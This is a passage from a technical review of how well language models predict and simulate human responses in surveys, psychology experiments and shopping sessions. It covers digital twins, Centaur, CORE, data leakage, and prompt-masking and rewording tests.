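The hundreds of extra answers hardly improved accuracy, and the difference between the top two rows could be chance. An accuracy of 0.75 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always chose the midpoint of a scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over it.

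Correlation across people is the better test of whether a model can distinguish between them. The full record raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The model given no information about the person scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

Correlations from other twin studies can look far higher because researchers calculate them differently. Park and colleagues got their figure of 0.86 for personality by comparing each person's five trait scores with the simulation's five. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a model that gives everyone that same pattern will do well on this measure without telling people apart.

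The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's own by 0.252 of the scale, from that of the model with no personal information by 0.175, and from that of the model with demographics alone by 0.132. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

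The records, as well as the language model, limit the twins' performance. For the 106 outcomes with enough participants, Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the full records together with some participants' real answers to the new questions. Even when trained on 650 people, XGBoost's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the remaining people's answers. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but the accuracy of XGBoost trained on only about 75. So the records contain little information about how people will respond in these studies, and the twins already use a fair part of the information that helps rank people.

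### Persona prompts in Psych-201

Binz and colleagues tested simpler descriptions on Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. They placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. They measured whether the interview raised the probability the model assigned to that person's actual responses.

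The effect was small, ranging from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02, and it was similarly small for base and instruction-tuned models. It stayed small even in experiments on development, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses. After 50 trials, a model may have learned more from how cautiously someone gambles than it could from their age. This could be tested by scoring only the first response of each session, when the model has no personal information except the description. Until then, the result shows only that a persona adds almost nothing to a record of behaviour, and personas may still help when there is no such record.

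### The case for richer personal data

The argument for richer data is that an interview or a long questionnaire can reveal how a person differs from others in the same demographic group. The strongest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' rerun with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the simulations matched people's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions, and how widely their answers varied on questions with ordered options.

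| Information given to the model | Answers matched | Spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.83 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.84 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would match 59.3% of answers, so demographics added about one point and the richer data added more than 13. Park and colleagues also repeated Peng and colleagues' check for individuality. Simulations given only demographics agreed more with a model given no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). With interviews and surveys, the simulations agreed more with the person (73%) than with that model (64%).

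The remaining gap in spread is not necessarily a mistake, because a good prediction leaves out the random part of a person's answer and so should vary less than the answers do. A conventional machine-learning model trained on other participants' answers matched 72.6% and had a spread of 0.85, almost the same as the best simulations. The narrow spread becomes a problem when researchers treat the predictions as a sample of people.

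Peng and colleagues' twins gained much less even though they also had rich data, probably because that data was less relevant to the questions. Park and colleagues' interviews covered politics, religion and family, which are also topics in the General Social Survey. They removed questions that the interviewer had effectively asked already, but estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the economic games, where life stories are less useful for predicting what someone will do, the richer data gave no gain.

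The two studies also used different models and different measures of accuracy, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap is due to relevance. Testing the same model on both sets of questions, with the same people, would show this. Independent tests are more valuable because there are commercial interests on both sides. Park and two others on the team co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people. Prolific, which recruits human participants, found in its own study of 996 Americans that simulated respondents can't replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

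HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, separates what a person thinks now from how that person would respond to something new. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the researchers interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best models inferred 77.6% of people's current views correctly but only 68.6% of their answers in new hypothetical situations. Two weeks later, the participants gave the same answers as before 85.7% of the time.

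The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. More rounds of interviewing did not reliably improve accuracy further, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 61.8% to 59.0%. In the healthcare questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person would change their mind only 49.4% of the time. When it correctly expected a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

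## Predicting the next response and reproducing whole behaviour

In many psychology experiments, people make dozens or hundreds of choices in a row, and each choice depends on how the earlier ones turned out. In a predictive test, the model sees a person's real responses up to some point and predicts that person's next one. In a generative test, the model does the whole task and sees only its own earlier responses and their results. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, does very well on predictive tests, but researchers disagree about how well it does on generative ones.

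### Training Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Others test memory, planning, category learning or choices between gambles. The transcripts have the same form as those in Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101.

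The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original total, that adjust each layer's computations. They trained the new parameters so that the model gave more probability to the responses people had made. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data.

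### New participants, new stories and new tasks

For the main test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 models, most from cognitive science, that were each designed for a particular kind of task. Further tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of people's responses.

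| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the response a person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

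The specialised models were at a disadvantage because each used the same parameter values for every participant, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur can adjust to each person using the earlier choices in the transcript. Llama had the same transcripts, though, so Centaur's lead over Llama must come from the training.

The new story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. In the original, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then look for treasure there. If a spaceship finds treasure after an unusual flight, a person who repeats rewarded choices will take it again, while a person who plans ahead will take the other spaceship, since that one usually goes to the planet with the treasure. For the three-option task, Psych-101 had bandits with two options and with more than three,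 but none with three. The specialised model kept the parameters it had learned with two options, which probably explains its score of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among the three options.

Logical reasoning was further from the training data. Binz and colleagues later found that Centaur's training also helped on the new tasks in Psych-201, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

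Predicting responses from new participants is much easier than predicting responses in new experiments. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and found that one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on held-out participants. Among eight of the models that they compared more closely, the best and worst were only 0.028 nats apart on held-out participants, but 0.244 nats apart on 18 new experiments, where larger models did better. On familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best model without the extra training, but only three did on the new ones.

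### Why a good predictor can be a poor simulator

Suppose a slot machine on the left pays out more often than one on the right, and after 50 choices the two swap. A person plays the left machine, stays with it for five choices after the swap, then plays the right one for the rest of the 100 choices. Now take a model that ignores rewards and gives a probability of 98/99 to whatever the person chose last. After the first choice, it has 99 left to predict, made up of 98 repeats and one switch, so

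NLL = −(98 × ln(98/99) + ln(1/99)) / 99 = 0.056

A coin flip would score 0.69. The repetition model's score looks excellent, and its likelier answer is right 98 times out of 99.

When run on its own, the model picks its first machine at random and has a 1 in 99 chance of switching at each later choice, whether it is winning or losing. About 37% of its runs never switch, 37% switch once and 26% switch more than once. The person played the better machine 95 times out of 100, while the model plays it 50 times on average.

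The model predicted well because the person's last choice reflected what they had learned about the rewards. In a generative test, the model doesn't have the person's choices, so it can't use that information.

Averaging also makes it hard to see how models differ on the choices that matter most. Suppose a second model, which does respond to rewards, normally gives a repeat a probability of 0.999 but gives a switch a probability of 0.2 on each of the five choices after the losses begin. Its NLL is 0.026, only 0.03 lower than the repetition model's. Over 99 choices, the difference adds up to 3 nats, so the second model gives the person's whole sequence of choices 20 times as much probability.

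In principle, a perfect predictor would also be a perfect simulator. If a model always gave each response the probability with which people make it, whatever had happened before, then sampling its responses one by one would produce whole sessions with the right frequencies. Real models make errors, and in a generative test each error becomes part of the history for the next response. A model can therefore reach situations that people rarely do, where there is little human data. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers in conversation, avoids this problem by giving the simulator a real customer's conversation up to a chosen turn and comparing only its next turn with the customer's. This shows how well the simulator predicts that turn, but not how far it would drift on its own.

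Centaur's predictions also depend heavily on people's earlier choices. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between money now and money later, it exceeded the estimated noise ceiling. This was possible because the estimate did not account for patterns across a person's choices. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each response separately, it reached only about half the ceiling, about the same as the specialised models.

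### Three tasks tested both ways

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur both kinds of test on three tasks. In the generative tests, they sampled each choice from the model's probabilities, then added the choice and its result to the prompt.

The first task was reversal learning, much like the slot-machine example. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swapped after 50 trials. The comparison data were synthetic, from 32 runs of a Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from rewards. After each choice, this model updates the value V of the chosen option according to

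new V = V + α × (reward − V)

where α is the learning rate and the reward is 1 or 0. Namazova and colleagues set α to 0.5, so an option valued at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one choice without a reward and to 0.2 after two. The model then favours the option with the higher value, but not every time. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, it would choose the better option 82% of the time.

Centaur predicted these synthetic choices better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it switched between options almost at random. Llama adapted more like the Rescorla-Wagner model.

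The data were synthetic, so this result doesn't directly measure how much Centaur's behaviour differed from people's. But people do change their choices within several trials of such a swap, so a run that never adapts also differs from human behaviour. The comparison with Llama is harder to interpret. Namazova and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, so the difference may not come only from Centaur's training on human choices.

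The horizon task tests whether people explore more when they have more time to use what they learn. Participants make four choices between two options as instructed, then either one or six free choices. With six left, it makes more sense to try the less familiar option, and people do this more often. The researchers fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model to data from 25 of the 31 participants and tested the predictions on the other six. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as this model, but when it made its own choices, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. Its choices also didn't improve over the six free choices as people's did.

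Six people is a small sample for a predictive test. Centaur was also trained on this task, so its training data may include some of the same people. The generative test used the sequences of all 31 participants and is the stronger part of the result.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the rule from feedback, and it changes without warning. The data came from 375 students, with a fifth held out for testing. A specialised model with four parameters beat Centaur both at predicting the next response and at reproducing whole behaviour. On its own, Centaur was much more likely than people to keep using the wrong rule after negative feedback and to abandon the right one after positive feedback.

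Centaur had not trained on card sorting, and it did worse than the specialised model even when given people's real choices. This is evidence that Centaur generalises poorly to some new tasks. The other two tasks, which were similar to ones in its training, provide the clearest evidence that a model can predict behaviour well without simulating it well.

### Centaur's own simulations

Binz and colleagues had also run generative tests and found that Centaur behaved much like people. On the horizon task, it averaged 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-step task, some of its runs repeated rewarded choices, some planned ahead and others mixed the two, as different people do. In a third task, participants predicted the moves of other players in economic games. Centaur correctly predicted the moves of human players 64% of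 the time, but those of artificial agents with matched statistics only 35% of the time, and people had shown the same pattern.

The horizon task is the only one that both groups simulated, and their different measures may explain part of the conflict. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and used a fitted model to estimate how strongly each run favoured uncertain options. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of choices left. A model can match people's scores and their overall amount of exploration without exploring more when it has more choices left.

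The test of the scores was also lenient. Binz and colleagues counted the averages as equivalent if they differed by less than 3 points. People's scores had a standard deviation of 2.90, so a model's average could differ from the human average by a full standard deviation and still pass.

The other tasks don't overlap, so both groups could be right about them. Centaur may simulate the two-step task well and reversal learning badly. A simple mistake in running Centaur seems less likely to explain the conflict, because Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz, its lead developer, for advice on using and evaluating it.

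### A later model from the same group

The closest Centaur's developers have come to replying is a new model called CORE. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) write that good prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of human cognition, and that reproducing people's behaviour in simulations is equally important. Namazova and colleagues had made a similar argument.

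CORE is a small network with a layered memory that stores the difference between what it predicted and what occurred. Binz and Schulz fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. It predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Some of this lead may come from the training data, since Centaur was trained only on the older Psych-101. For comparison with CORE, the researchers also tested an ordinary transformer, the usual design for language models, and it too beat Centaur overall.

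For the generative test, AI agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script to check for the effects the original study had reported. Binz and Schulz simulated as many participants as each original study had. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, or if the original researchers had predicted no effect and the simulation showed none. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects. It reproduced all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement, probably because it contains no information about the world beyond the experiments.

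Some of the 17 failures may be weak evidence against CORE. Six were in the right direction but not significant, and when the researchers redrew samples of the original size from the human participants, some of these six effects appeared only 65–85% of the time. On the other hand, the test didn't require effects to be the right size, and it used experiments from the collection CORE was trained on.

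The versions of CORE with a part removed give further evidence that a model can predict responses well and still simulate behaviour poorly. With only one layer of memory, CORE still had a lower total NLL than Centaur (about 361,000 against 389,000), but it reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects. It kept simple preferences between options but lost most effects that depend on learning during the experiment. Testing Centaur on the same 67 effects would evaluate its simulations much more broadly than the few tasks either group has tried.

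### Which test a use requires

A model used to simulate a study has to be tested generatively, because a simulated study has no human responses for the model to follow. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find the experimental designs with the largest effects and to estimate how many participants a study needs. If Centaur does not reproduce the horizon effect, a researcher who used it to plan a study of that effect might wrongly drop the study.

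The spread of simulated behaviour also matters. Suppose simulated participants show the right average difference between two conditions but vary only 70% as much as people. The effect will look 1.4 times as large relative to the spread, and a researcher who uses the simulation to choose a sample size will recruit about half as many people as the study needs.

A predictive test is enough when the model will always have the person's real responses. A tutoring program that chooses a student's next exercise can base each prediction on the student's actual answers, so its mistakes don't build up in the response history.

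Predicting the next response is also enough when researchers use a model to find what a theory has missed, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the Moral Machine. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that broke this rule, where people took a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted mix of the two strategies, which fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Centaur never had to do the task on its own. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a new network for the purpose.

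The two tests are the same for a survey with a single question, because there are no earlier responses to base a prediction on. They can differ more as the task gets longer.

### Predicting real shopping sessions

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested predictions outside the laboratory. Their data, which appeared in a 2026 conference paper, cover 31,865 sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to the data collection. At each step after the first, the model received the current page and everything the customer had done so far, then predicted the next action (a click, a search or closing the window). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including the search words or the product clicked.

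The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 4.25% to 17.26% after training on other sessions, along with explanations Claude had written for each action. On a smaller set of 692 sessions from 51 people, the same method reached 35.14%, compared with 21.28% for GPT-4.1. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

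Exact matching is a strict standard. Lu and colleagues point out that even the same person might not repeat a typo or a half-random click. Without an estimate of how consistent shoppers are, it is hard to say how far 17% is from the best possible score. The models also read a simplified version of the page's code, while customers saw pictures and layout.

The models' mistakes were systematic, though. People searched an average of 2.82 times per session, often to correct a previous search, and rarely used filters. The models without special training tended to stick with the first search, use too many filters and buy too often. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train and test such models on completing tasks, which in a shop means buying something. The trained Qwen model corrected searches more like people did, for example by changing "tee conector" to "tee connector".

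The models were also poor at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 20%, and the trained Qwen model had 34%. Of all sessions, 14% ended in a purchase. If the same was true of the test sessions, a rule that always predicted a purchase would score 24%, better than DeepSeek-R1.

Lu and colleagues conclude that such models may already be useful for trying out a website's design or simulating its traffic, but not for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page and can depend on small differences in behaviour. Their caution about A/B tests is well founded. Their claim about design and traffic needs a generative test, in which the model produces whole sessions itself, because a simulated visitor has no real customer's clicks to follow. A model that buys too readily even when it can see what the customer has done so far could produce very unrealistic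 sessions on its own.

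## Leaks, shortcuts and stimuli that separate rival models

A model can predict people's responses well because of a leak, meaning that its training data contained those responses or something very close to them. Researchers look for leaks by controlling what could have been in the training data. A model can also rely on a shortcut, a regularity that lets it predict responses without using the information people used. The repetition model in the slot-machine example did this when it predicted a gambler's choices without using the rewards. Researchers look for shortcuts by changing the model's inputs in the test.

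### Five grades of held-out data

Suppose 100 people answer the same 50 questions, and a researcher trains a model on 90 of them and tests it on the other 10. A model that only stored the average answer to each question would do well on this test but could not predict answers to a 51st question. To support a broader claim, the researcher has to keep more out of the training data. The table lists five kinds of test, from least to most strict.

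| What is new in the test | What a good score rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The model memorised particular people | It learned the average answer to each item |
| Items | It learned the averages for these items | It relies on wording that all the items share |
| Cover story | It relies on the words of the story | It learned how this one task works |
| Experiment | It trained on data from this task | The original language model had read the results |
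| Unpublished experiment | It had read the results | It had read about very similar studies |

The first four grades concern the data researchers themselves used to train the model, while the fifth concerns everything the underlying language model was trained on before that. Centaur's magic-carpet test reached the third grade and its logical-reasoning test the fourth. Neither reached the fifth, because both used published experiments. Papers rarely print every participant's responses, so this may not matter much for predictions of single choices, but papers do describe how people typically behave.

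A new experiment can also be very similar to the old ones. Oh and Gobet, whose 14 small models were nearly tied on familiar experiments but far apart on new ones, broke down the new experiments by type. Their score was

(ln k − NLL) / ln k

where k is the number of options, so even guessing scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. On four new bandit tasks, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.38 and the 0.6-billion version 0.32. On seven other tasks, most of them about language or attention, the scores were 0.49 and 0.28. The training data were full of bandits, so the small model had already learned most of what it needed for those. The other tasks probably depend more on what a model learned from ordinary text, which favours the larger one.

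Training on psychology experiments didn't always help with new ones. On the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.28 to 0.63. On an arithmetic task, the Qwen and Llama versions scored between 0.66 and 0.72, against 0.69 for guessing, although Centaur scored 0.55. A single average over "new experiments" therefore depends heavily on which experiments the researchers chose. Centaur's developers say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", which Hullman and colleagues give as an example of a broad claim based on a sample of tasks.

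Other researchers have run fourth-grade tests on social science. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models called Socrates on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that, on studies absent from the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of people's answers. But when Oh and Gobet ran the same model on Psych-101, Centaur's training collection, its average NLL was 8.65 nats, while guessing would score about 1. An NLL that high means the model gave almost no probability to the keys people pressed, probably because it had learned to answer in a different format. The new studies it had generalised to resembled the ones it was trained on.

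### Checking whether the model has read the results

Language models' training text includes journal articles, so a model asked to predict the result of a famous experiment may repeat the published one. Aher and colleagues therefore required that a proper simulation include no earlier data from the experiment in either its procedure or the model's training data. They acknowledged that this is hard to enforce when someone else trained the model.

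One check for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a dataset or questionnaire and see whether it continues word for word. Another is to measure how quickly the text becomes predictable. After the first few words of a memorised passage, the model can predict the rest with near certainty, whereas a new passage remains harder to predict. Binz and colleagues ran this second kind of check on the Psych-101 transcripts and found no evidence that Llama had memorised them. These checks are good at finding copied text, but a model can have learned that a certain message raised trust in vaccines without being able to reproduce a line of the paper.

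Publication dates give a better test of whether the findings were in the model's training data. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, then took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.85, which was at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

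GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the results of experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. If GPT-4 had been recalling published findings, it should have done worse on these experiments. The high correlation is therefore strong evidence that recall of the results doesn't explain the overall score. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at unpublished studies, because a correlation also depends on how widely the effects in a set vary.

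The date test has limits because many of the unpublished experiments presumably resembled earlier ones, with a persuasive text followed by questions about attitudes. Learning from similar studies is legitimate, and human experts do it too, but the result then mainly supports predictions about more experiments of this kind. The version of the study that Nature later published also includes 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

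GPT-4 also predicted effects around twice their real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A researcher who used these predictions to choose a sample size would recruit only about a quarter of the people needed. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the people made some different errors.

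Another check is to compare the model with experts who haven't seen the results, since a leak could give the model a score that no expert could reach. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can large language models help predict results* for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts. Similar scores don't rule out a leak, but they show that GPT-4's score was achievable without one. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07, so a good result for one model is little evidence that another will do well.

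The date test is getting harder to run. Hewitt told Stanford that newer models have been trained on more recent studies and may also find the answer by searching the web during the test. Researchers can turn off web search, but a model released this year may still have trained on a paper from last year. Researchers may therefore need an archive of studies that have never been online.

The alternative is to make the predictions before collecting the human data. A team led by Rotem Monsa at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem did this in an iScience study published in August 2026. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one based on the chapters on personality disorders in the psychiatric manual DSM-5 and the other on astrology books. It then predicted the average answer to each question and which answers would correlate. The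 600 adults who filled in the questionnaires afterwards gave answers close to the predictions.

GPT-4 couldn't have memorised answers to these questionnaires, because none existed when it was trained. The questions were less new. One, about how often people suspect others' motives, closely resembled questions in older questionnaires. GPT-4 also wrote the items it was tested on, which may have made them easier for it to predict. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that GPT-4 could invent personality traits from a Bosch oven manual, which suggests that much of the content came from the model rather than the source text. A fair baseline would be a rule that people agree with flattering statements and disagree with unflattering ones, which alone might predict much of the variation in average answers.

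Models don't always predict new data well. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with digital twins, and the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. The results differ from those of Monsa's team partly because Monsa's team predicted averages, while Peng and colleagues predicted individual answers.

### Removing the task from Centaur's prompt

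Testing on held-out data can't rule out every shortcut, because the held-out data may contain the same regularity. If people in every experiment tend to repeat their last choice, a model that has learned only this tendency will do fairly well with new participants and in many new experiments. To find out whether a model relies on such a regularity, researchers can remove part of the prompt and see how much worse its predictions get.

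In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur on four experiments, separating the prompt's description of the task from the record of the person's earlier choices. Given only the earlier choices, Centaur still predicted the next one better than models designed for the task. In other tasks, when they removed the earlier choices and kept the task description, Centaur did worse than the specialised models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices and that it may be insensitive to the task itself.

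Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, also tested four tasks, the ones Centaur had fitted best. In the first of three conditions, they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In the second, they deleted everything except the participant's key presses. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J after the marker that comes before each response, regardless of the rest of the text. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* describes this order as "Please choose option A", but the experiment used J.

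Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two. With only the key presses, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding inferred that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data. Still, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt than in any of the three conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

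The specialised models were not hard to beat. The table gives the NLL on Liu and Ding's four tasks with the full prompt, using scores that Binz and colleagues published and Oh and Gobet compiled.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with related options | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judgement from several cues | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
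| Planting trees in two gardens | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning several related tasks | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

In the garden task, people accept or reject each tree, and the specialised model predicted their choices worse than a coin flip would. A version of Centaur that had lost all useful information and guessed evenly would therefore beat that model without using any shortcut. Llama, which had no training on psychology experiments, beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Centaur without proper instructions also beat Llama with them on two tasks. This is stronger evidence, but it shows only that Centaur's training had taught it something useful that it could apply without the instructions.

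The instruction to output J is also a questionable test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, not to follow instructions. In the transcript, the person presses other keys after being told to press J, so anyone who understood both the instruction and the transcript would conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. The first response of the session would be a fairer test, because nothing in the transcript contradicts the instruction yet.

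Deleting the instructions leaves a similar ambiguity, because a careful reader could still work out the task from lines in the garden transcripts such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree". Liu and Ding make this point about Xie and Zhu's experiment, and they wrote the misleading instruction partly to avoid this ambiguity.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Oh and Gobet wanted to know whether a model uses the content of the trials or only their layout. They divided each transcript into the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the person's earlier choices. They then tested eight of their models on 27 experiments from Psych-101, using four versions of the prompt.

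The new, masked version keeps the layout of every trial but replaces the content with placeholders, so that a small white triangle becomes "a shape" and a reward of 50 becomes "some points". It also reduces the instructions to a list of the possible responses. A model should still do well on this version if it predicts the next choice from the pattern of the text, but not if it uses the triangle or the reward.

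They measured how much information the model retained as

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

For a choice between two options, ln k is 0.69. If a model's NLL rises from 0.45 to 0.49, R is 0.84. If it rises to 0.72, which is worse than a coin flip, R is about −0.11.

| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
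| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Masking the stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7% of the total drop in R from 1.00 to −0.26. The abstract describes this as 75.7% of learned information, which understates the effect because R fell by 0.96 at this step and the models lost everything they had gained over guessing. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and removing the trial layout for 11.7%.

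This is good evidence that earlier choices are not enough. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two tasks with dependent choices that they had examined, both among the 27, but it didn't hold on average. The findings also conflict partly because the papers used different baselines. Oh and Gobet compared the models with guessing, while the two earlier papers compared Centaur with specialised models, at least one of which did worse than guessing.

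In 18 of the 27 experiments, each removal of information made the predictions worse. Five of the nine exceptions involved only prompts on which the models were already doing no better than chance, but in the other four a model did predict better with less information.

Scores below guessing also complicate the interpretation, because a model that merely lacked information could give every option the same probability and score 0. A score of −0.12 requires confident wrong predictions, which suggests that the strange placeholders distorted the model's predictions as well as removing information. The masking test therefore shows that these models depend on the content, but it may exaggerate how much the content improves prediction. A cleaner measurement would train one model on full transcripts and another on masked ones, so that each is tested on the format it was trained on. If the second model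 predicted nearly as well, the earlier choices and the layout would contain most of the useful information.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials, 50 times for each prediction. In one experiment, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets of objects were independent, so their order shouldn't matter, and the trained models' predictions barely changed. In the other, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so order did matter, and the predictions changed. The second result is more useful, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order in the first experiment.

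Liu and Ding's finding about instructions still holds. When the instructions were removed, Oh and Gobet's models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, and they too were tested on experiments they had trained on. A person who had done the same task many times could also skip the instructions. But a researcher who changes one sentence of the instructions to see how people's behaviour will differ can't assume that such a model's predictions will reflect the change.

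The masking experiments are also limited because Oh and Gobet masked the prompts of their own smaller models, not Centaur's, and used only familiar experiments. The results don't show which information the models rely on in new experiments, where they predict less well and a shortcut would be most harmful.

### Changing a few words

Removing part of the prompt produces text that no participant ever saw. Rewording tests avoid this by giving both people and the model a normal item and a slightly altered version. The researcher then compares how much people's answers change with how much the model's answers change.

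The bat puzzle shows how such a test can expose memorisation. If the colony grows by the same number of bats every day instead of doubling, the answer becomes 30, and most of the people who were wrong before would be right. A model that had memorised the original would look like an excellent reasoner on the first version but might still answer 59 on the second, a mistake few people would make.

Schröder and colleagues applied this method to moral judgement in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took the kind of moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changed a few words in ways that greatly changed the meaning. The models' ratings of the new items, even Centaur's, differed notably from people's and from one another.

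A model can get a high correlation on the original scenarios just by telling mild actions from severe ones, yet do badly on the changes. Suppose people rate one action 2 out of 7 and the reworded version 6, while a model rates them 2 and 3. The two versions share a topic and nearly all their words, so the model can get the change right only by responding to the part of the meaning that differs. It is therefore better to correlate changes in the model's ratings with changes in people's than to pool all the ratings, since pooling brings back the easy distinctions. Changes are noisier than single ratings, though, so a rewording test needs more raters per item.

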